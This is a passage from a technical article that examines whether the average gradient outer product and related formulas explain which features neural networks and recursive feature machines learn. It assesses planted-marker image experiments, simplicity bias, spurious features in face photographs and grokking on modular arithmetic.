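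Loss gradients are tiny in a well-trained network, but their sum can equal something as large as $W^\top W$ because FACT divides it by the small weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$. Take a network with two weights, $f(x) = awx$, trained on one example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with loss $\tfrac12(f - y)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. At the best solution, $a = w$ and $w^2 = 0.99$. Weight decay makes the output slightly too small, so the error is $-0.01$. Dividing the error by $-\lambda$ gives 1, and multiplying by the sensitivity $aw = 0.99$ gives 0.99, which is $w^2$. FACT can recover the size of the weights from such small errors because the gradients they produce exactly balance weight decay.

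Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues compared the three formulas in ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) until the loss on a batch was at most 0.001. At that point FACT generally had a higher correlation with the NFM than the AGOP or the equivariant version did. *FACT*, the later version of their paper, makes clear that they used the power $1/2$ for the AGOP in every layer. In a linear network of the same depth, the correct power for the first layer would be $1/6$, so part of FACT's advantage may come from using $1/2$. For deep linear networks they used $1/L$, and the AGOP then had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the NFM. FACT's was 0.999 or above at every depth.

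A larger gap appears on a dataset that they built for the purpose. Each example has four inputs and the label

$$y = \tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 ,$$

where $\tau$ is small. Nearly every example is the same point, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. With a tiny probability $p$, an example instead has each of its inputs drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer whose units square their input, so it can represent the function exactly.

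In the experiment $\tau$ was 0.02 and $p$ was 0.00001. At the common point the gradient of the target is $(0.02, 0.02, 0, 0)$, which contributes 0.0004 to the AGOP entries for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The target is far more sensitive to $x_3$ and $x_4$ on the rare examples, but these examples are so improbable that they contribute less than 0.00002. The AGOP is therefore concentrated on the first two inputs. The NFM is concentrated on the last two, because computing $x_3x_4$ takes much larger weights than computing $0.02\,x_1x_2$, and weight decay keeps every weight as small as the function permits. After a million training steps, the cosine between the AGOP and the NFM was below 0.068, while for FACT it was 0.994.

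By the accompanying theorem, for any fixed exponent and any positive number, some choice of $\tau$, $p$ and $\lambda$ pushes the cosine below that number at the minimum of the training objective. The construction is a worst case, with 99,999 identical examples in every 100,000, and it does not suggest that the AGOP fails like this on photographs. Rare situations contribute little to the AGOP because it is an average over the data, but a network that has to get them right still needs weights for them.

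Every stationary point satisfies the FACT formula, including one where the network has only memorised its training data, so FACT alone cannot explain why training ends at one solution and not another. FACT also requires weight decay, because the formula tends towards zero divided by zero as $\lambda$ goes to zero. It therefore does not apply to the original grokking run on division modulo 97, which used no weight decay. FACT also describes only the end of training, whereas grokking happens in the middle, before the weights have settled. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between FACT and the NFM was low for most of the run and then rose sharply to nearly 1, although a symmetrised version of the formula did somewhat better during training.

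## Image experiments with a planted marker

High correlations show that the two matrices are similar, but not that either one reveals what a network relies on. A better test uses training data with a planted feature, so that the right answer is known in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran three such experiments for their 2022 preprint, all on fully connected ReLU networks, and presented the results as evidence that the neural feature ansatz explains simplicity bias, spurious features and grokking. The networks' first layers pick out the planted features. But the experiments don't show why the networks favored those features over others, so they are much weaker evidence that the ansatz explains these phenomena.

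### Digits beside photographs

The largest experiment borrows its design from Shah and colleagues, who had joined digits to photographs so that either half was enough to predict the label. Radhakrishnan's group built 50,000 joined images of 32 by 64 pixels from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept a fifth for validation. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 64 units, whose first-layer weights started very close to zero. When they displayed the diagonal of the first layer's NFM as an image, it was bright on the digit and showed little on the photograph. The AGOP had a similar pattern, and the Pearson correlation between the two matrices was 0.8504.

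For a colour image of this size, each matrix has 6,144 rows and columns, so a correlation of 0.85 did not arise by chance. It is still well below the 0.97 to 0.998 that the same group measured in the first layers of its face networks.

The swap test by Shah and colleagues did not show where the network discards the photograph. The NFM picture suggests that this happens at the first layer, at least in a fully connected network. The preprint reports no swap test for the joined images, so it relies on the NFM picture as evidence that the network ignores the photograph.

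An RFM also concentrated on the digit when trained on similar joined images that paired each kind of object with its own digit. This preference therefore requires neither layers nor gradient descent.

### A star in the corner

The next experiment used a far smaller planted feature. Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, each 96 by 96 pixels, and pasted a star into the upper-left corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fits in a box of 7 by 8 pixels, so it covers at most 56 of the 9,216 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. They trained the same kind of five-layer network. The diagonals of both matrices had high values at the star's pixels, and they conclude that the network relies solely on the star.

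"Solely" is a strong word to base on a picture of the diagonal, which shows the largest entries well but can hide many small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 112 red and green values inside the star's box each had an entry of 1, and the other 27,536 colour values each had an entry of 0.005. The picture would look black outside the star, but the entries there would add up to about 138, against 112 inside. If one jittered every colour value independently by the same tiny amount, more than half of the resulting variance in the output would come from the photograph. The real entries outside the star may be much smaller. A swap test, with black stars on trucks and gold stars on planes, would settle whether "solely" is right. The preprint includes a test of that sort for lipstick in face photographs, but not for the stars.

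### A star that the network finds late

The grokking experiment used a star of the same size and a small, imbalanced dataset of 500 planes and 53 trucks. A lit star marked the trucks and a black one marked the planes. The test set had 800 images of each class, also with stars. The network had two hidden layers.

The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images while its test accuracy stayed at roughly 80%. At that point its NFM showed no sign of the star. As training went on, the star's pixels grew brighter in the NFM and test accuracy rose to 99.38%, or ten mistakes in 1,600 images.

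The class imbalance accounts for part of the early gap between training and test accuracy. A model that always answered "plane" would be right on 90.4% of the 553 training images but only 50% of the test set. When the network's test accuracy was 80%, it was recognising 60% of the trucks if it classified every test plane correctly. It had learned something useful from the photographs, but not enough to overcome the imbalance. The original grokking experiment had no such mismatch between its training and test sets.

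It is unclear why the star took so long here, because the preprint does not vary the settings one at a time. According to the preprint, the small, imbalanced dataset was chosen to enable grokking, but other settings also differed from the 1,000-image experiment. The network had fewer layers and a different optimiser, Adam. Its first-layer weights started fifty times larger, with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is close to a common software default for an input of this size. Larger starting weights push training towards the lazy regime.

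The star's being black may matter too. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, and a black pixel is an input of zero. Plane images therefore contribute nothing to the gradient for the weights on the star, which comes only from the trucks, about 42 of them after the validation split. Once the network classifies those trucks correctly by other means, their errors are small and little gradient remains to strengthen its use of the star. This explanation is untested, but it involves only the data and the ordinary gradient, not the AGOP.

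The RFM version is easier to interpret because only the re-weighting changes between rounds. On the same images, its training accuracy was 100% in every round, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%, so the improvement came from the re-weighting. If the RFM classified all the planes correctly at the start, it recognised only 93 of the 800 trucks. The rise was gradual partly because Radhakrishnan and colleagues added ridge regularisation to slow the process and make the change in the matrix visible. Without it, the RFM reached 100% test accuracy within one round.

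### The same star as shortcut and solution

Both experiments use the same star marker and photographs from the same collection, and in both the matrices have large values in the same corner. In the 1,000-image experiment the star is a spurious feature that lets the network avoid learning what a truck looks like, whereas in the 553-image experiment the network must find the star to generalise.

The difference lies in the test images. Suppose someone swapped the stars on the 1,600 test images, so that trucks had black stars and planes had lit ones. If the network had come to rely only on the star, its test accuracy would fall from somewhere near 80% to almost zero instead of rising from 80% to 99.38%, at the same point in training and with the same change in the weights. One would then describe the experiment as a network gradually coming to rely on a shortcut.

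The AGOP depends only on the model and its training inputs, so it contains no information about which correlations will hold later. It can direct a person's attention to the corner of the image, but the person has to know that real trucks don't appear with stars. The experiment is also limited as evidence about grokking. It links the rise in test accuracy to a change in features, but the new feature generalises only because the experimenters put it in the test set. Modular arithmetic is a better example here, because the rule that fits the training questions also gives the right answers to the rest.

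### From influence to simplicity

The preprint's argument that the ansatz implies simplicity bias is short. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Simple and spurious features correlate strongly with the labels.
2. Changing such a feature therefore changes a trained model's prediction more than changing other features does.
3. By the ansatz, a network amplifies its inputs in proportion to their influence on the prediction.
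4. Learning therefore reinforces the simple or spurious features.

If "correlate" means "predict", the premise gives the digit no advantage over the truck, since both always predict the label correctly.

The premise holds up better if it refers to linear correlation. Shah and colleagues used an artificial input, called a 3-slab, that equals 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. This input determines the label completely, but if −1 and 1 are equally common, its linear correlation with the label is zero, because its high and low values both belong to the same class. An input that is positive for one class and negative for the other has a strong linear correlation. It is then sensible to define a simple feature as one that a linear rule can exploit.

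It also fits the first step of gradient descent. From zero starting weights, the first update points along the label-weighted sum of the inputs. With labels of −1 and 1 and balanced classes, a 3-slab contributes nothing to this sum on average, whereas a linear feature contributes in proportion to its size. This is a good reason for linear features to get a head start, but it comes from the gradient with respect to the weights and doesn't require the AGOP.

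The second step has a more serious problem, which is that a feature's influence on a trained model depends on what the model has learned. If a network had learned to recognise trucks and ignore digits, changing the truck would alter its output and changing the digit would not. The AGOP would then highlight the truck, and by the third step the network would amplify the truck. The argument works equally well for any feature the network already uses. To conclude anything about simple features in particular, one has to assume that the network uses them, which is what the argument is supposed to explain.

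### A calculation with one training example

A small calculation illustrates the difference between the first preference and what re-weighting adds to it. It uses a linear model with two inputs and one training example, $x = (2, 1)$ with label $y = 1$. Either input alone is enough to fit the example, so both predict the label equally well.

Many linear functions $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ give the right answer. Minimum-norm regression picks the one with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is always a multiple of the example itself:

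$$w = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = \left(\tfrac{2}{5}, \tfrac{1}{5}\right).$$

The weights are in the ratio 2:1. The larger input gets the larger weight because a given change in that weight changes the output more. This difference arises without computing an average gradient outer product (AGOP).

The gradient of $f$ is $w$ everywhere, so the AGOP is

$$ww^\top = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

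Now re-weight the inputs as an RFM does. With feature matrix $M$, the linear kernel is $x^\top M z$, and the new weights are a multiple of $Mx$. If $M$ keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, which is in the ratio 4:1, then $Mx$ is proportional to $(4 \times 2,\ 1 \times 1) = (8, 1)$. The diagonal of the next AGOP is in the ratio 64:1, so the following fit has weights in the ratio $64 \times 2$ to 1, or 128:1. One more round gives 32,768:1. Using the square root of the diagonal slows this down, and using the full matrix stops it:

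| Fit | Diagonal of the AGOP | Square root of the diagonal | Full AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Second | 8:1 | 4:1 | 2:1 |
| Third | 128:1 | 8:1 | 2:1 |

With the full matrix, $Mx = w(w^\top x)$ is a multiple of $w$. The new fit therefore has the same direction as the old one, and since it must give the same label, it is the same function. This holds for any exact linear fit, whatever the number of examples. The full AGOP can change the features only when the fitted function is nonlinear, as with the Laplace kernel.

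Even with the diagonal, re-weighting only amplifies an existing preference. If the example is $(1, 1)$, the weights stay in the ratio 1:1 in every round. Measuring the second input in smaller units, so that the example becomes $(2, 10)$, makes the previously losing feature win, with weights in the ratio 1:5 in the first fit and 1:125 in the next. In this example, input scale and the rule for the first fit determine which feature wins, while the AGOP sets the size of the gap.

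The star RFM updated only the diagonal of its matrix, so this runaway growth is relevant to it. A fully connected network may behave differently. According to the preprint's one-example proof, if the first layer starts at zero and only that layer is trained on this example, the network responds only to the direction $(2, 1)$, however long training lasts. The ansatz holds exactly at every step, and the preference for the larger input never grows.

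### What counts as simple

The preprint assumes that the digit and the star are the simple features. Most people would agree, but researchers have defined simplicity in several ways, and a feature that is simple under one definition is not always simple under another.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a piecewise linear decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. A single threshold needs one piece, and an input whose classes alternate over five regions needs four. The star needs one, because brightness at a single pixel is enough. Nobody has counted the pieces for CIFAR photographs, which Shah and colleagues treat as the complex half by analogy with the artificial inputs.

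A definition that applies to any trained model comes from Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. It has three conditions:

- A projection $P$ keeps only a few directions of the input.
- The output hardly changes when one takes the part of an image that $P$ keeps and combines it with the remaining part of another image.
- A separate model trained only on the remaining part still reaches high accuracy.

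The last condition requires the directions the network ignores to contain something useful. Without it, the definition would also count a network as biased for correctly ignoring useless directions.

The pictures in the preprint suggest another measure, the concentration of the AGOP in a few entries. Concentration is easy to compute, but it covers only part of what Morwani and colleagues require. It reflects sensitivity to small changes, whereas they test large ones by mixing whole images. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the image contained useful information. A good classifier trained on digits with blank space beside them would also have a concentrated AGOP, but ignoring the blank space would not make it biased.

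Two small examples show how much the measures can disagree. Suppose the label is the sign of the sum of 100 pixels. The boundary is one straight piece and the function depends on one direction, so the feature is simple under both published definitions, yet the diagonal of the AGOP is spread evenly over all 100 pixels. Now suppose the label depends on a single pixel, and the classes alternate over five ranges of its value. The diagonal is bright only at that pixel, although the boundary needs four pieces. A few bright pixels therefore show that a feature uses few pixels, but not necessarily that it is simple.

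Whether a feature counts as simple also depends on the features it is paired with. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined three kinds of image: plain patches with one white corner, digits and CIFAR photographs. When the patch determined the label and a digit was only correlated with it, the network followed the patch on 100% of test images. The digit, which is simpler than a photograph, is therefore the more complex feature when paired with a patch.

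Networks do use complex features when the simple one doesn't fully determine the label. In another of Du's datasets, the digit 1 always came with either a car or a cat, and the label depended on the photograph. When a test image contained a 1, the network answered "automobile" or "cat" 99.73% of the time. It used the photograph to choose between the two, so it classified 99% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. In the preprint's experiments, by contrast, the stars and digits always fully determined the label.

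*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) defines simplicity by description length. A model's total description length is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to correct its predictions on the training labels. Suppose a crude model takes 100 bits to write down and 0.2 bits per example to correct, while a better one takes 500 bits to write down and needs no corrections. The crude model has the smaller total below 2,000 examples, and the better one has the smaller total above that. On a coloured-digit task, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order this calculation predicts.

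If a star and a photograph both predict the label perfectly, neither needs extra description for each example, so the theory predicts that the network will use the one with the shorter description, however much data there is. In both star experiments, that is the star. But the theory compares finished models at different dataset sizes, so it does not explain why a network trained on a fixed set of 553 images should first find a worse solution and only later rely on the star.

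### Causes of the first preference

Several recent papers address the step that the preprint leaves out. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises the distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The digit and the truck are equally predictive, so the explanation must lie in their availability. The AGOP shows which features a model uses, but it doesn't measure their predictivity or availability.

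A feature can be more available because it is larger in the input. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks classified digits as low or high, with 90% of the low digits coloured red and 90% of the high ones green. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the total variance in the images. The paper concludes that networks learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data early in training, as in the calculation with $(2, 1)$.

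The star fits this account less well. Even if half the images had a lit star, it could make up a quarter of the variance only if the other colour values had a standard deviation of about 5% of their range, which is very low for photographs. The star's advantage more likely comes from the fact that each of its pixels changes by the full range between classes and always indicates the correct class.

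In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a proof for a problem in which the inputs don't differ in size, because each is either −1 or 1. The true label is $-x_1x_2$, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone is correlated with it. A third input, $x_3$, equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. They trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using fresh examples at each step.

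In a very short first phase of training, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight. The weights on $x_3$ then grow exponentially and overtake the other weights. Once the network classifies most examples correctly using $x_3$, the errors shrink, learning slows down, and the product $x_1x_2$ stays suppressed. At the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% where $x_3$ agrees with the label and close to zero where it doesn't. This happens even with roughly enough data for the network to learn the product if $x_3$ were absent.

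The theorem requires exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the product too, without forgetting $x_3$. Their analysis explains why one feature gains influence before another, which the argument from the ansatz does not. It follows the growth of the weights directly, without the AGOP. That growth would presumably also cause an AGOP computed during training to highlight $x_3$.

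Morwani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their data, a threshold on one input separates the classes, while the other inputs separate them only with a more complicated rule, if at all. Under several assumptions, including an infinitely wide hidden layer and training in the rich regime, a one-hidden-layer network ends up using only the simple input. The proof relies on an earlier result that such training, if it converges, maximises the margin, which is the smallest amount by which the network gets any example right. Every hidden unit in the final network responds only to that one input, so the NFM and the AGOP are proportional and the ansatz holds, but the explanation doesn't depend on it.

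The margin may not be the only cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proves for linear networks that shortcuts can dominate the decision even when one controls for the margin. Its analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, the fixed kernel that very wide networks implement in the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues also find simplicity bias in that regime, for a narrower class of data. These results are hard to explain with the ansatz, because the NFM stays close to its initial value in lazy training, so the bias cannot come from weights that have adapted to the AGOP.

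*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work that finds simplicity bias in untrained ReLU networks with random weights. But training choices also matter. In the experiments in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025), each image contained a bright digit that determined the label and a dim one that was only correlated with it. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the bright digit and were more accurate on the test set.

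Re-weighting still played a role in the star experiment. The RFM began at 55.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so its fixed kernel made little use of the star. But its first fit must have been sensitive enough to the star's pixels for the AGOP to pick them out, and re-weighting turned that slight sensitivity into perfect test accuracy. A reasonable interpretation is that the data and the learning rule produce the initial preference, and feature learning makes it stronger and more exclusive.

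An experiment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) is consistent with that view. Yunis trained a network on digits joined to photographs and recorded the top singular vectors of its weight matrices, the directions that each layer amplifies most. The first layer's input-side singular vectors are the top eigenvectors of the NFM. Yunis then trained again while removing the recorded directions from every update, and repeated the process. Blocking these directions made later networks carry substantially more information about the photograph in their middle layers. The method failed on larger image-classification networks.

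## Finding a spurious feature in face photographs

Radhakrishnan and colleagues added the stars themselves, so they knew which corner to check. Their preprint also includes a test on photographs they hadn't altered. They trained a fully connected ReLU network on 40,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to judge whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network got 90.79% of the test images right, but when they displayed the diagonals of the first layer's NFM and of the AGOP as pictures, the bright pixels were at the eyes.

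They checked this by editing the test images. Giving every test face one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, to 87.13%. Replacing the eye region that the AGOP marked lowered it by 27.22 points, to 63.57%. For an RFM trained on the same task, the lip swap lowered accuracy by 6.02 points and the eye swap by 39.06.

The swap is much better evidence than the picture. The AGOP reflects only tiny changes to the training images, whereas the swap changes a whole region at once, by as much as real faces differ, and the network's wrong answers are counted on new images. Since every face ends up with the same eyes, the network can no longer use that region to tell faces apart. The lip swap serves as a control, because if any pasted patch confused the network, new lips should have been about as harmful as new eyes.

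### What the swap leaves open

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the AGOP to choose the eye region, so it consists of the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, but the other region was simply the lips. A mask chosen by sensitivity should harm the network's performance more even if both masks are the same size, and the preprint does not report how many pixels either one covers. A fairer control would replace equally large regions around the mouth, nose and forehead.

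The size of the drop can also depend on which eyes replace the originals. Suppose a network computes $3e + l$, where $e$ is 1 for eyes with make-up and −1 for eyes without, $l$ is 1 for lips with lipstick and −1 for lips without, and a positive total means "lipstick". If every test face gets made-up eyes, the total is 4 or 2, so the network always answers "lipstick" and scores 50% on a balanced test set. If every face gets neutral eyes with $e = 0$, the total is just $l$ and the network scores 100%. A large drop therefore shows that the eyes can outweigh the lips, but not that the network ignores the lips. Reporting false positives and false negatives separately would show whether the network gives every face the same answer.

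The edited faces are also unlike any the network saw in training, because pasted eyes may not match the skin tone, lighting or angle of the head. The small effect of the lip swap suggests that visible seams alone don't explain the result, although a larger mask would leave longer seams.

It is unclear which network produced these numbers, because the figure's caption describes five hidden layers but the methods section describes two, with five units each. If the methods section is right, the first layer reduced 27,648 colour values to five numbers, and a network that narrow may have had to rely on one cue where a wider one would use several. However, on the lipstick task, the top eigenvector of the NFM in a network with 1,024 units per layer had a correlation of 0.999 with the RFM's. Since the RFM depended heavily on the eyes, the wider network probably did too, but the preprint reports no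 swap test for it. All of these models also read each pixel at a fixed position, unlike the convolutional networks commonly used for photographs, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image.

The eyes are a spurious feature under a causal definition, because wearing mascara doesn't make anyone's lips red. But the correlation between eye make-up and lipstick is real, and it held in the test set, where it helped the network reach 90.79% accuracy. Eye make-up would be a reasonable cue for estimating how many people in a crowd wear lipstick, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular person does, because it fails on people with red lips and bare eyes. The preprint gives no separate accuracy for such people.

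The network may also use the eyes to guess a person's sex, and swapping whole eyes cannot separate that from detecting eye make-up. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) altered face photographs to change one classifier's output and measured how other classifiers responded. On a scale where a classifier's response to its own alteration is 1, the outputs for lipstick and heavy make-up rose together, by 1.26 or 0.39 depending on which classifier the alteration targeted. The outputs for lipstick and "male" moved in opposite directions, by about 0.4 whichever was targeted. These were different networks, but the result suggests that a lipstick detector could use the eye region partly to guess a person's sex.

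### Keeping 2% of the pixels

The eye swap shows that the network depends on the pixels the matrix highlights. Another experiment in the preprint tests whether such pixels are enough on their own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on several CelebA tasks and ranked each image's 27,648 colour values by their entries on the diagonal of the first layer's NFM. They kept the top 2% (553 values) and blanked out the rest. New networks of the same design, trained from scratch on the masked images, were consistently more accurate than the originals.

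They did the same with RFMs, using the RFM's own matrix to choose the pixels:

| Task | Pixels kept | Accuracy with all pixels | Accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42% | 90.92% | 94.06% |
| Moustache | 1.66% | 88.15% | 91.32% |
| Goatee | 3.40% | 89.40% | 91.19% |
| Eyebrows | 1.44% | 74.36% | 78.11% |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43% | 86.66% | 88.72% |
| Smiling | 1.76% | 89.62% | 91.24% |

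Masking cannot add information, so it presumably helps by removing irrelevant inputs in which the model could find chance patterns. The preprint presents these results as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a network with random starting weights contains a smaller network that, when trained alone, can match or outperform the trained full network.

The experiment would be a better test of the matrix if it included other ways of choosing pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that a random 2% might also do fairly well, and ranking pixels by their correlation with the label might do as well as the NFM. The rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the procedure keeps the right pixels. On the lipstick task, it would mostly keep the eyes, and the new network might well score higher on the test set even though its input no longer included the lips.

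### What an average over photographs hides

The eyes show up in the AGOP because they are in roughly the same place in every CelebA photograph. Many real shortcuts vary in position. For example, the preprint mentions surgical ink on the skin, which some networks have used to predict that a lesion is malignant and which can be anywhere in the picture. Suppose the ink covers 1% of each image, is equally likely to be at any position, and is the only thing that affects the output. Each pixel then matters in one image out of a hundred, and the diagonal of the AGOP is a uniform grey.

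Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, deal with moving patterns by cutting each image into small overlapping patches. They take the gradient with respect to each patch and add up the outer products over all patches and images:

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{p} \nabla_{p} f(x_i)\, \nabla_{p} f(x_i)^\top ,$$

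where $p$ runs over the patches and each row of $W$ is one of the layer's filters. For 3-by-3 patches of a colour image, the matrix has only 27 rows and columns. In AlexNet and VGG13, two convolutional networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer. A kernel machine that re-weighted its patches this way could classify digits placed at random in a noisy background far better than one with a fixed kernel.

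But adding up the patches discards their positions, so the matrix shows what kind of small pattern the network responds to, but not where it occurs. To see where, one has to apply the matrix to a particular image. In the first layer, the patterns are mostly edges. A matrix learned from house numbers also picked out the edges of objects in ImageNet photographs, which Beaglehole and colleagues present as a sign of its generality. This generality is a drawback for finding spurious features, because a lesion and an ink mark both have edges. Beaglehole and colleagues did not include a known spurious feature in their experiments.

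Textures such as fur or grass are difficult for a similar reason. A texture is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so the diagonal, which treats each pixel separately, cannot represent it. The off-diagonal entries can represent textures, but there are hundreds of millions of them, too many to read by eye. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a more direct test, which removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad shapes to fine detail, and checks how the network's performance changes.

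Averaging also understates features that matter only in a few images, as it did with the rare examples in the dataset built to test FACT. Even when such a feature is visible, the average does not show when the network uses it. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the label depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. A single RFM identifies all seven inputs as relevant. The xRFM method computes an AGOP on a sample of the data, splits the data in two along the AGOP's top eigenvector, repeats this until the pieces are small enough, and trains a separate RFM on each piece. In this example the first split is on $x_0$, and training on each half then reveals the three inputs that matter there. On records of New York taxi tips, the pick-up location was important in one piece of the data and less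 so in another. The networks that Du trained on digits and photographs also used features conditionally, with the photograph used to choose between the labels that went with the digit.

Finally, a network may rely on a feature that it builds in its deeper layers and that has no simple description in pixels. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that no single layer of a vision model is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while later ones mostly lose the feature that should matter. One can compute an AGOP at a deeper layer, but its entries then refer to hidden units, and someone still has to work out what those units represent. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) also examines the network's internal representation, but without the AGOP. It looks for directions shared by images from different classes that get the same prediction.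 One such direction could represent a watery background, wherever the water is in the picture.

### Single-image maps and early clusters

The most familiar alternative is a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect a network's output for one image. In its simplest form, it is a picture of the gradient with respect to the input, so the diagonal of the AGOP is the average of the squared maps. The average adds no information, but with it nobody has to look through 40,000 separate maps. The separate maps can show an ink mark in one photograph and a lesion in the next, but only if somebody looks at the right photographs. A compromise is to sort the maps into clusters and inspect a few from each, so that averaging doesn't hide an unusual strategy. *Bias in the Shadows* lists this among existing methods for finding spurious features.

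Another approach looks for unusual images instead of important pixels. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analyse a two-layer network early in training, when it still behaves almost linearly. They prove that the influence of a spurious feature grows in proportion to its squared size and to how much more often it appears with one class than with the other. The network's outputs therefore move towards the right answer faster for images that have the feature than for images that lack it. Their method, SPARE, stops training after an epoch or two, groups the images in each class by the network's output, and then trains with the smaller groups over-represented.

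SPARE was also tested on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and the person's sex as the spurious feature. An ordinary network averaged 94.9% accuracy but only 47.7% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. SPARE raised accuracy on the worst combination to 90.3% and lowered the average to 91.1%. The lipstick network averaged 90.79%, but it too could be much less accurate on some groups of photographs.

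SPARE also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a set of ImageNet photographs, the network misclassified many frogs as insects, and one cluster of insect images had green leaves in common. Saliency maps for individual images confirmed that the network was responding to the leaves. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the images without the shortcut, compared with 78.8% to 85.4% for three other methods. Leaves vary in position and shape, so an AGOP over whole images would be unlikely to reveal them.

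The AGOP has an advantage over SPARE when a shortcut has no exceptions. Every training image in the star and digit datasets follows the shortcut, so SPARE has no smaller group to find, but the AGOP still shows where the shortcut is.

### Later uses of the matrix

In most recent work with the AGOP, researchers look for features they have named in advance. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained RFMs on the internal activations of language models to detect hallucinated, harmful, toxic or untruthful text. They needed labelled examples of each concept, in some cases as few as 64. Methods that included an RFM usually beat purely linear ones on their seven benchmarks, but often narrowly. On one test of hallucination detection with Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination with an RFM scored 93.8% and the best without one 93.5%. When they used only a single layer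 of activations, logistic regression scored 92.8% and the RFM 91.6%.

The gradients in this work are those of the RFM, not of the language model, so the AGOP shows which directions in the activations help to predict a label, but not whether the language model uses them. Beaglehole and colleagues test this by adding the top eigenvectors to the activations, and the model's text changes accordingly. Like the eye swap, this is a test by intervention, but it still begins with a concept that somebody has thought to label. Nobody would have thought to label eye make-up before seeing the picture of the lipstick network. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also begin with labelled concepts. The first uses RFMs to detect motivated reasoning, and the second compares them with linear probes on text about companies' environmental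 and social conduct.

There seems to be no published benchmark that compares the AGOP with other detectors of spurious features, and no method that uses it to remove them. *K-Inverse-RFM* lists uses of RFMs from tabular prediction to steering language models, but does not include finding shortcuts. The xRFM paper leaves to future work even the broader comparison with standard measures of feature importance, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. CelebA would be a convenient place to start, because several detectors already have results on its hair-colour task. However, its faces are so well aligned that it would favour the AGOP, so a fair benchmark would also need shortcuts whose position varies between images.

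## Kernel machines that learn modular arithmetic late

Modular arithmetic is a fairer test of grokking than the star experiment because nobody has to plant the feature that generalises. Power and colleagues discovered grokking on this kind of task, and Mallinar and colleagues later trained recursive feature machines (RFMs) on it. The RFMs grokked modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In their conference slides, Mallinar and colleagues describe this as the first case of a non-neural model grokking modular arithmetic from data.

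### Digits without an order

The inputs use one-hot encoding, which represents a number by a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. Modulo 3, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 become 1 0 0, 0 1 0 and 0 0 1, and 1 + 2 = 0 becomes the input 0 1 0 0 0 1 with the label 1 0 0. In the main experiments the modulus is 61, so each question has 122 inputs and 61 outputs, and the full table has 3,721 questions. The model's answer is the number whose position has the largest output. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, confirmed that an RFM trained on a random half of the table can get all the other questions right.

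One-hot encoding removes the order of the digits. Nothing in it indicates that 4 comes after 3, because any two different digits are equally far apart. An ordinary kernel machine therefore sees only how many digits two questions have in common. An unseen question $(a, b)$ may share its first digit with some training examples and its second digit with others, but it never shares both with the same one. The output for answer $\ell$ then has to take the form

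$$f_\ell(a, b) = c_\ell + u_\ell(a) + v_\ell(b),$$

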